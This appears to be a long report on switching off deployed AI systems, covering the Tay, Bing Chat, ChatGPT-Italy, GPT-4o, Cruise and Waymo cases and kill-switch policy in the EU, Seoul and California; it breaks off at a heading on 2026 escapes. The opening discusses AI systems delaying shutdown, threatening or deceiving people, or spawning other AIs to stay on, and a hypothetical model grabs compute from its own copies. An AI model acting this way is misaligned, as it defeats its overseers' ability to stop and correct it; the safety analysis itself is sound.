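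The third condition requires the system to have exactly the goal its designers intended, which training may not achieve. A system trained to complete every objective it receives might postpone its shutdown until it had finished the secondary task. Worse, a system with a badly stated goal might destroy everything around it to stop, or first create other AI systems to keep it off. Soares and colleagues' warning about an overly generous shutdown reward also applies here, since a system that cannot reach the button could threaten or deceive people into pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson consider this problem less serious than it looks. Conitzer's design addresses it by ensuring that anything able to manipulate people already has an easier route to the button.

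Even a working valve could cause trouble if people depended on a system for years before it found a way to switch itself off, perhaps through a newly published discovery. Returning to an earlier version might not help, because the same discovery could let that version shut itself down too. Conitzer therefore prefers escape puzzles that a system solves at once or never.

The fourth condition concerns how developers respond to a shutdown, since they would have a strong commercial reason to restart the system. A restart might be justified if they studied the event and found that the ability was harmless. But if they merely strengthened the inner sandbox and tried again, they would be disabling the valve, much as plant operators bypass a safety function that trips too often. Conitzer fears that competing developers would do this repeatedly until a system could escape the outer sandbox too.

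## Pulling back AI products already in use: chatbots and driverless cars, 2016 to 2026

Operators of the AI products in this section had difficulty noticing faults and choosing how much to switch off and when to switch it back on. None of the products interfered with its own shutdown. An operator can restrict or withdraw a chatbot for every user within hours because it runs on the operator's servers. Stopping a driverless car can create a new hazard because the car is in traffic when something goes wrong.

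### Tay and Bing Chat

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay adapted to the people it talked to and would repeat phrases on request, and users soon had it posting racist and sexist abuse. Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* reports that Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets by then.

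Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised and said Tay would return only when the company could better anticipate malicious users. Microsoft accidentally put it back online during a test on 30 March. Tay posted about taking drugs and then repeated the same message until Microsoft took it down again. Microsoft never relaunched it, and in December 2016 introduced a different chatbot, Zo, which avoided politics and religion.

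Withdrawing Tay ended the abuse and inconvenienced few people, because nobody yet relied on it. Microsoft could have taken the smaller step of disabling the repeat function. But Tay had also generated offensive tweets without that function, and Microsoft had no earlier public version that it knew to be safe.

Microsoft had more at stake seven years later, when it opened a preview of a new Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot on 7 February 2023. Testers published conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them, and it told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft reviewed the first week in its series of posts *The new Bing & Edge* and traced the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions. Such a chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation so far. Microsoft thought that a long conversation could confuse the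 model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages.

On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to clear the conversation and start a new one. This was a form of throttling, which means limiting a system's speed, frequency of use or number of users without shutting it down. Microsoft said that most users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The cap therefore prevented the long conversations in which the chatbot misbehaved, while leaving most searches unaffected.

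Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* describes a backlash against the limits on social media, after which Microsoft raised them to six turns per conversation and 60 per day. Microsoft raised the daily limit to 100 on 24 February (Neowin, *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*, 2023). By 1 June, it allowed 30 turns per conversation and 300 per day (Windows Central, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, 2023).

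Thirty turns is twice the length at which Microsoft had first seen problems. The company was also changing the chatbot's software during those months, so the cap was probably not the only reason it could allow longer conversations again. But the cap gave Microsoft time to make those changes while the product kept running, and each increase was small enough to reverse if the old behavior came back.

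### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

In 2023 Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, decided to stop ChatGPT in the country. On 20 March a software fault had let some users of OpenAI's chatbot see the titles of other people's conversations and had exposed some subscribers' payment details. On 31 March the Garante announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. It also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, did not tell people what it collected, and did not check users' ages.

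The order concerned personal data, which OpenAI had to process to run the service, so the company blocked access from Italy and refunded Italian subscribers. In April the Garante set out what OpenAI would have to do by the end of the month. OpenAI published fuller privacy information, gave people a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and asked users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after four weeks.

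The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured one effect of the block by comparing the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools that hide a user's location, which suggests that some of them bypassed the block.

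The suspension led OpenAI to make changes it had not made on its own, and the service returned once they were in place. The suspension did less to protect the people it covered while it was in force, because it could not remove their data from models OpenAI had already trained. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over the same matters, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

### The rollback and removal of GPT-4o

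OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. People posted conversations in which it praised absurd business plans and endorsed a decision to stop taking medication.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version of GPT-4o. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI replaced the model gradually to keep the service stable.

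At Knight Capital, a rollback had spread the fault to more servers. OpenAI was in a better position, because hundreds of millions of people had been using the earlier GPT-4o until a few days before, and nothing else had changed since. But a rollback affects only future conversations, so it did not help anyone who had already acted on the model's bad advice.

OpenAI could also have caught the problem sooner. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its automated tests looked good and users in a trial liked the new version. But user approval is a poor test for sycophancy, because flattery pleases users, and OpenAI had no specific test for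 it.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT. This was a product change rather than an emergency withdrawal, but it showed how users react when a model disappears without notice. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, while others used it for companionship and described losing a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore it for paying subscribers. He later said it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on in their work.

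OpenAI gave two weeks' notice the next time. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. People protested again, but OpenAI did not reverse the decision.

The episode supports Conitzer's worry that people may be reluctant to switch off a system that benefits them. A company that had to withdraw a popular model for safety reasons would face the same complaints and could not give two weeks' notice. But users' dependence on a model can also be a reason to withdraw it. Families who sued OpenAI in 2025 alleged that GPT-4o had contributed to their relatives' suicides.

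### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car can cause harm by stopping in the road, whereas a chatbot that stops replying does no further harm by itself. When a driverless car's trip cannot or should not continue, the car should end up in what is known as a minimal risk condition. Standard J3016, from the engineering body SAE International, defines this as a stable, stopped condition to which a person or the automated system brings the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash.

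Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a "minimal risk condition" need not be the lowest-risk option available, and that J3016 itself disclaims any safety scope. A car that has stopped in a traffic lane meets the definition even if a truck is approaching from behind or an ambulance needs to get past. Pulling over to the kerb first would usually be safer, but the car would have to keep moving, and it may be stopping because its sensors or software are no longer reliable.

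Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, dealt with this by grading faults. Its scheme had five "degraded states":

| State | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Keeps working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip under tighter limits, then returns to base |
| 3 | A fault that puts its driving ability at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the side of the road |
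| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the backup system, steering clear of places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

In the last three states the car parked with its hazard lights flashing, and staff came to collect it. The less a car could still do, the sooner it stopped, because every extra manoeuvre relied on abilities it might have lost. Separate software chose the response to a collision, based partly on what the car had hit and where. The car made an emergency stop if the collision was more serious and pulled over if it was less serious.

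### The Cruise collision of October 2023

That software made the wrong choice on 2 October 2023. The most detailed account is in two reports, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent, that Cruise commissioned and filed with California's utilities commission (Cruise, 2024).

At about 9:29 p.m. a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The Nissan's driver fled. Counting from the moment the Cruise car hit her, the sequence was as follows:

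- **0 seconds.** The front of the car struck the woman at 18.6 mph. She was so low and so close that the car itself hid most of her from the laser sensors used to locate an impact, and the software recorded a collision from the side.
- **1.78 seconds.** The car came to a halt with the woman underneath.
- **1.83 seconds.** It moved off again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.
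- **Within 5 seconds.** Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car and saw that it was already pulling over.
- **5.8 seconds.** One wheel had been slipping against the woman's body, and its readings no longer matched those of the others. The car entered a degraded state and began to stop.
- **8.8 seconds.** The car came to its final halt.

Exponent concluded that the root cause of the second movement was the software's misclassification of the collision as a side impact, because a frontal classification would have led to an emergency stop. A map error also contributed. The car was already in its target lane, the outermost one, but the map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software kept searching for a place to stop. Exponent found no broken hardware.

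The car's fault monitoring eventually limited the harm, although it never detected a person. Without the wheel-slip reading, the car might have dragged the woman up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent thought the car might not have been able to avoid hitting her, but Koopman, citing figures in Exponent's report, calculates that it would have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. The dragging was easier to avoid, because the car had already stopped and only needed to stay where it was. It waited a twentieth of a second before moving again, far too short for anyone in Arizona to see what had happened. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation before moving would have avoided the dragging.

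Cruise's stranded taxis had repeatedly blocked streets and obstructed fire crews, and Koopman suggests that criticism of this may have influenced the company to design its cars to get out of the way quickly. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had asked the company to halve its fleet. This reduced the opportunities for an accident, but the remaining cars still ran the same software.

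#### The suspension and its cost

Cruise kept its fleet running after the collision. Its chief executive called the event extremely rare and pointed to the company's overall safety record. On 24 October, 22 days after the collision, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless operation with immediate effect, though the company could still test cars with a human at the wheel. Within days Cruise paused driverless service in every city, and in November it recalled 950 cars for a software update. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, recorded the defect as an attempt to pull over "instead of remaining stationary".

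The DMV said it acted partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise employees had shown officials a video of the collision without mentioning the dragging, and poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing it. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead the officials, but the firm was working for Cruise and did not interview them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in a federal criminal case that it had submitted a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

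Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise never resumed driverless service for the public. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

A software update had corrected the specific fault within weeks, so the suspension could have been short. But regulators can limit a restriction to the faulty part of a service only if they trust the operator's account of the fault, and Cruise had lost that trust.

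### Waymo cars in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, became the main driverless taxi operator in San Francisco after Cruise withdrew. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in the city and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at intersections with their hazard lights on, and some blocked traffic.

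Waymo explained afterwards that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes sends a request to remote staff to confirm that the way is clear. These requests are usually rare, and staff answer them quickly. That Saturday, the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and they waited where they were, although nothing was wrong with them. Waymo's cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day.

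It is sensible for one car to stop and ask for remote confirmation, but when hundreds stop for the same reason, they can block streets that fire engines need. Backup sensors in a chemical plant have a similar limit, because a shared fault can affect them all at once. The backlog of requests also qualifies the lesson of the Cruise crash, since a car that waits for confirmation needs someone free to give it.

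Waymo suspended its service that evening, directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. The suspension prevented new rides but could not by itself clear cars already stopped in intersections. Waymo resumed service the next day. It then changed the software to account for regional power cuts, so that the cars would cross intersections with less delay when the traffic lights were out.

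### Barring Waymo from freeways

Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. The company stopped freeway rides nationwide in May 2026, after several of its cars drove into lanes closed for construction. It recalled nearly 4,000 cars (KFBK, *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix*, 2026) and updated their software to handle road closures better (Barmann, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, 2026). It began restoring freeway rides at the end of July.

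The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV declared Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune). The order covered driverless testing as well as passenger service (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026).

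The order applied only in California, but Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets and to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

This was a partial control, because it took the cars off the kind of road where they had failed and left the rest of the service alone. A complete ban would have carried its own safety risk if Waymo's figures are right. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company counted 82% fewer injury crashes than it would expect from comparable human drivers. Waymo's freeway service was young, so most of those miles were probably on city streets. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fortune that such totals are hard to interpret because the software keeps changing. But the November incidents did not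 suggest that the cars had become more dangerous in the city, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from those incidents.

The restriction will last until Waymo shows the DMV that its cars can safely detect and respond to hazards such as construction zones and emergency vehicles. It was still in force on 28 November, when *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reported a further recall. By then, Waymo had counted 11 cases of its cars entering closed freeway lanes and had no final fix.

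### Which actions were quick, reversible and effective

| Action | Time taken to act | How long it lasted | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft withdraws Tay | Less than 24 hours from launch | Permanent, apart from an accidental return | Ended the abuse |
| Microsoft caps Bing Chat | 10 days from launch | Relaxed within days, and further over four months | Prevented the long conversations that had gone wrong |
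| Italy suspends ChatGPT | 11 days from the data leak | Four weeks | Led to better privacy information; some users evaded the block |
| OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o | 3 days from the update | The faulty version did not return | Ended the flattery in new conversations |
| California suspends Cruise | 22 days from the collision | Driverless service never resumed | Removed the danger and, in the end, the service |
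| Waymo pauses service in the power cut | The same day | About a day | Limited, because cars had already blocked intersections |
| Waymo leaves freeways in May 2026 | After several incidents | About two months | Worked only while it lasted |
| California bars Waymo from freeways | 6 days from the Burlingame incident | Still in force in late November 2026 | Removed the known danger and kept city service |

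The Bing cap and the GPT-4o rollback come closest to being quick, reversible and effective. In both cases the operator could return to something it already knew was acceptable, which was short conversations for Bing and the previous version of the model for GPT-4o. Microsoft had no such fallback for Tay, so although it withdrew the chatbot quickly and effectively, it could not bring it back. The suspension of Cruise was effective but slow, and it did permanent damage to the business.

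Waymo could easily reverse its pauses in freeway driving. This was a weakness in July 2026 because the company put its cars back on the freeways before its software could reliably recognise a closed lane.

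## The kill switch enters AI policy, 2017 to 2025

### The European Parliament's robot charter

In January 2017 the news site Phys.org ran the headline *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017). Members of the European Parliament, led by Mady Delvaux of Luxembourg, were calling for EU rules on robots. The full Parliament adopted their resolution on 16 February by more than three votes to one, according to the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*.

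The term "kill switch" entered AI policy in an annex to the European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The annex contains a model licence that advises designers to build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" consistent with reasonable design objectives. The licence doesn't specify who should be able to use the switch, how fast it should work or what condition it should leave the robot in. It had no legal force, because the resolution only asked the European Commission to propose a law.

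The same annex contains a voluntary code for robotics engineers, which covers undoing a robot's actions as well as stopping them. Under its principle of reversibility, a robot should have a model of which actions can be reversed and how, so that a user can return to the last good stage of the work. For example, the robot could unpack a box it had packed wrongly. Some actions, such as sawing a plank in the wrong place, can't be undone, so the robot can only stop.

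The Commission never proposed the robotics law, but in April 2021 it proposed the broader AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024.

### The "stop" button in the EU AI Act

The AI Act places many of its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software used in hiring, education, law enforcement, migration and the courts, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires such systems to be designed so that people can oversee them while they run. The overseers must be able to interrupt the system "through a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

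The reference to a safe state improves on the 2017 text because stopping a program does not always leave things safe. A program that ranks job applicants is safe once it stops, because the applications can wait for a person. A program that controls pressure in a city's water network is also high-risk, but the network may not be safe if the program stops sending commands, so the provider (the company that puts the program on the market) has to plan for a simpler controller or a human operator to take over.

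The overseers must also be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its decisions. All these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves providers some discretion.

Providers build the controls, and deployers, the organisations that use the systems, operate them. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to give this task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If deployers have reason to think a system may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

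None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but technical standards and official guidance were late. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the EU postponed them through an amending law, the AI Omnibus, published on 24 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

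The Omnibus also changed how the Act applies to machinery. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, legislators worried that the AI Act and the machinery regulation would overlap, so they moved machinery to sector-specific rules. AI in a factory robot will therefore come mainly under machinery law, which already has rules on emergency stops.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under other rules. *Article 93* of the Act lets the European Commission request that a provider reduce a serious risk, restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first discuss the problem with the provider, and can make any remedies the provider offers binding. Although these measures are formally requests, a provider that fails to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's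 enforcement powers over such models began on 2 August 2026.

### Deployment corrections

Customers usually reach a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, through an app or another online interface, so the developer can restrict it in many ways short of switching it off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, organised these restrictions into a plan for responding to incidents. The plan drew on cybersecurity practice.

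They argued that tests before release will miss some dangers. Some appear only when a model interacts with other systems or with malicious users. Others appear when people make a released model more capable, for instance by connecting it to other software.

| Restriction | Examples | Preparation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| On users | Block certain people or groups, or admit only approved customers | Identify users, including those who reach the model through another company's app, and draw up the approved list |
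| On frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or connected applications | Decide which essential customers to exempt |
| On capabilities | Filter outputs, reset conversations, limit how far the model can act alone, or retrain it to remove a dangerous skill | Build filters and monitoring, and test that a repair works without causing new faults |
| On uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or stop the model from browsing the web | Write a policy on permitted uses and check who the customers are |
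| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut power to its servers, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review | Arrange fallback systems and contract terms, and decide who may order the shutdown |

Microsoft's cap on Bing conversations, introduced eight months before the paper, was a capability restriction under this scheme. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and people begin using the model to run a campaign against a small country's government. The company restores the limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. It lifts the limit months later, after identifying the people responsible and restricting them.

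Another scenario ends in a full shutdown. At 1 a.m. a model begins hijacking requests meant for other copies of itself to get more computing power for a task. Users receive irrelevant replies, and when more than 3% of responses are marked unsatisfactory, an automatic limit suspends the service for all but essential users. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that somebody has hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader shuts the model down, as the company's plan allows. The automatic limit gives a person time to make the more serious decision. But the exemption for essential users lets the fault continue, and about 15% of their requests go wrong in the meantime.

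Some preparation applies to every restriction. O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers:

- work out which dangers they might face, and set a threshold for acting on each;
- state in a written plan who can make which decision, including when senior staff are unavailable;
- agree with important customers on a replacement, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff;
- reserve the right to restrict the service in their contracts, with exceptions to any guaranteed level of availability.

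They also suggested a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutdown. Offshore platforms use the same principle. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a later report linked to the framework, described the restrictions as a spectrum and said they depend on continuous logging and monitoring.

#### Why companies hesitate to withdraw a model

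A company that withdraws a model breaks the products its customers have built on it. O'Brien and colleagues expected this to damage the company's reputation, drive customers to competitors and, if its contracts don't allow for a withdrawal, expose it to legal claims. The harm grows as more people depend on the model. Few people relied on Tay or Galactica when they were withdrawn. Galactica, Meta's model for scientific writing, had been available for only three days.

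Competition makes companies more reluctant to withdraw a model. A cautious company bears the cost of a withdrawal while a less cautious one keeps selling. The cautious company may also expect freely available models to reach the same abilities soon, so that withdrawing its own would achieve little. O'Brien and colleagues proposed shared industry procedures and possibly a mutual fund, like those of shipowners, to cover part of the loss when a company has to withdraw a model.

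Users protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o in 2025, which supports the prediction about dependence. The framework itself is less well tested. Its scenarios are hypothetical, and O'Brien and colleagues left open how companies should divide the authority to act. They also limited the framework to models whose developers control access, because developers largely cannot enforce the restrictions once anyone can download a model.

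### A switch in the chip

A developer cannot shut down a copy of its model that someone else is running. But training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. In early 2024, two groups of researchers examined whether the chips could be used to enforce a shutdown.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, described a licence that expires. CNAS (2024), the Center for a New American Security, published a similar idea in *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. A chip licence of this kind would work roughly as follows:

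1. The chip's maker adds a security processor, or updates the chip's built-in software (its firmware), so that the chip checks for a licence before it runs.
2. A regulator approves a licence for that chip. The maker issues it with a digital signature, which nobody can forge without a secret key.
3. The chip verifies the signature and runs until the licence expires.
4. The owner applies for another licence. If the regulator refuses, the chip stops or runs more slowly.

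This is a dead man's control, because the regulator doesn't have to send a stop command or even be able to reach the chip. Fist said in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024) that a licence could also depend on a safety test, so a developer could deploy a model only if it scored above a set level.

A firmware update could add a basic version to some existing chips. The chips would need to reject firmware that the maker has not signed, prevent owners from reinstalling older firmware that lacks the licence check, and keep a secure record of used licences when the power is off. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the time, appears from public documents to do all three.

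Shorter licences let a regulator cut off an owner sooner, but they also mean that a breakdown in the licensing service stops more chips. Suppose licences last 30 days, renewals fall evenly through the month, and owners can't renew early. If the regulator decides to cut off an owner, that owner's chips run for another 15 days on average. If the licensing service breaks down for three days, about a tenth of all licensed chips stop needlessly. With one-day licences, a refusal to renew takes effect within a day, but the same breakdown stops every chip. Expiring licences are therefore better suited to enforcing rules on smugglers or banned laboratories than to stopping a model that is doing harm now.

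#### How a chip licence could fail or be misused

A chip's owner might tamper with it. CNAS therefore distinguished between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, which need different defences. For example, seals and inspections may deter owners who fear discovery, but other owners could openly take a chip apart. Someone could also steal the signing key, and chips already sold without the licence check would keep working unless their owners updated them.

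A licence system that works may pose the more serious danger. Sastry and colleagues warned that attackers, or an AI system acting against people's wishes, could use a remote disabling mechanism to shut down computing infrastructure, causing large financial losses and possibly endangering lives. A government could also abuse the power. They called the idea highly speculative and its robustness unproven, and thought it might be justified only if the expected harm from AI was extremely high.

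They also discussed a milder control, under which chips could communicate at full speed within an approved group but only slowly with chips outside it. Owners could still use the chips, but could not efficiently combine them into a cluster large enough to train a frontier model.

CNAS proposed starting with firmware that would tie an exported chip's operating licence to the terms of its export licence. In the following years, legislators showed more interest in locating chips than in disabling them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The bill would require advanced chips to have security mechanisms before export, possibly including periodic location checks. That month, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* still described chip licensing as a future option for governments.

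In July 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in its H20 chip. In August the company replied publicly that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them. In December it announced optional software that could help data centre owners confirm where their chips were.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu AI. CNBC reported that the pledges included a "kill switch", and Fortune reported that the companies had agreed to one to prevent "Terminator-style" risks.

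The commitments do not mention a kill switch or any device for stopping a running model. The companies promised to:

- assess the risks of their frontier models before and during deployment, and where appropriate before training;
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it;
- explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and what they would do if a model reached one;
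- in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

The headlines presumably referred to the last promise, which is closer to withholding a model from release than to shutting down one already in use. A company could keep this promise without any means of rapid shutdown, and even an excellent shutdown system would not prevent it from breaking the promise by releasing a model it should have held back.

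The commitments were voluntary, each company set its own thresholds, and nobody had the power to enforce the promise to stop. The companies agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several did, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which let outsiders compare the companies' later conduct with their published frameworks.

### California's SB 1047

California came closer to requiring a shutdown capability. Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some expensive modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a full shutdown promptly.

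The final bill defined a full shutdown as stopping:

- the training of the model;
- the model itself, if the developer controls it;
- all derivatives of the model that the developer controls, such as copies and modified versions.

The developer also had to write a safety protocol detailing the conditions under which it would order a full shutdown. The bill did not set those conditions or require any intermediate steps.

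Another clause required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. If a hospital network or electricity company had built a model into its operations, the developer could not assume that shutting it down was safe. But the bill didn't require the developer to arrange fallbacks for such customers, which O'Brien and colleagues had recommended, or specify what to do if running the model and shutting it down were both dangerous.

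#### Copies outside the developer's control

The bill's opponents focused on open-weight models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. When a company such as Meta publishes a model's weights, people download them, modify them and run the model on their own computers. The developer has no connection to those copies, so it cannot shut them down.

An early draft of the bill defined a full shutdown as covering all copies and derivatives of a model, without clearly limiting it to those the developer controlled. A developer could not have complied after publishing the weights, so critics argued that the bill would effectively ban open release. The amended bill limited the shutdown to models the developer controlled.

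The amendment did not end the dispute. In August 2024 Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote in Fortune that programmers would hesitate to build on models that somebody might shut down. The amended bill would not have required developers to disable copies that others had downloaded. But it could still have discouraged companies from publishing weights, because it would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing or enabling catastrophic harm. Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the bill's threshold, so the concern was mainly about later models.

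The amendment also exposed the opposite weakness. If criminals used a published or stolen model to attack a power grid, a full shutdown under the bill would stop the developer's copies but leave the criminals' copies running. The control would help against a fault in the developer's own service but do little against misuse elsewhere. The EU's power to recall a model has the same practical limit.

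Cloud companies could shut down some of the other copies. O'Brien and colleagues had observed that most large deployments run in data centres that rent out computing power, whose owners could help to identify and stop a harmful one. SB 1047 would similarly have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models. This requirement would not have covered clusters outside the law's jurisdiction or people's own computers. Chip licences were meant to extend control further, but they would have put a switch in equipment that the public and other governments would have to trust.

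A developer that wants to be able to withdraw a model therefore has to decide before publishing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues recommended looking for other ways to provide the benefits of openness, such as access for outside researchers. Supporters of open release answer that independent inspection, competition and local control of software are valuable partly because no company can take the model away. A hospital program that runs on a downloaded model, for example, is protected from the kind of sudden withdrawal that upset GPT-4o's users.

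#### The veto

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but gave several reasons for rejecting this bill:

- It selected models by their cost and size, although smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. Newsom thought this could give the public "a false sense of security".
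- It did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. It applied strict standards to even basic functions of a large system.
- Rules for AI should rest on evidence about what systems can do, and should adapt as the technology changes.

Newsom raised no specific objection to the shutdown requirement, but his argument about small models applies to it, since requiring a switch only on the largest models leaves the others without one. However, the largest models were the most likely to develop new dangerous abilities first, and their developers could best afford the precautions. The EU had used more than one test, regulating some systems by their use and general-purpose models partly by the computing power used to train them.

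### What SB 53 kept

A year later, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, also by Wiener. The law, called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, drops the cost test and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
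| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Safety plan | Required, including the conditions for a full shutdown | Large developers must publish one and follow it, including how they respond to critical incidents |
| Reporting of incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
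| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Duties on operators of computing clusters | Yes, including the ability to shut down a customer's resources | None |

SB 53 still addresses loss of control, but through disclosure. A developer must report losing control of a frontier model if someone dies or is injured as a result. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to evade its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Large developers must explain how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will get around oversight. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

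These duties could help with the lack of timely information that delayed action at Knight Capital and Cruise. But a report that arrives 15 days after an incident cannot stop it, and a developer can comply with SB 53 without testing any way to shut down its models. The next year, new bills and an order from the state brought back the debate over the shutdown requirement that California dropped in 2025.

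## The escapes of 2026 and how AI companies now stop their own systems

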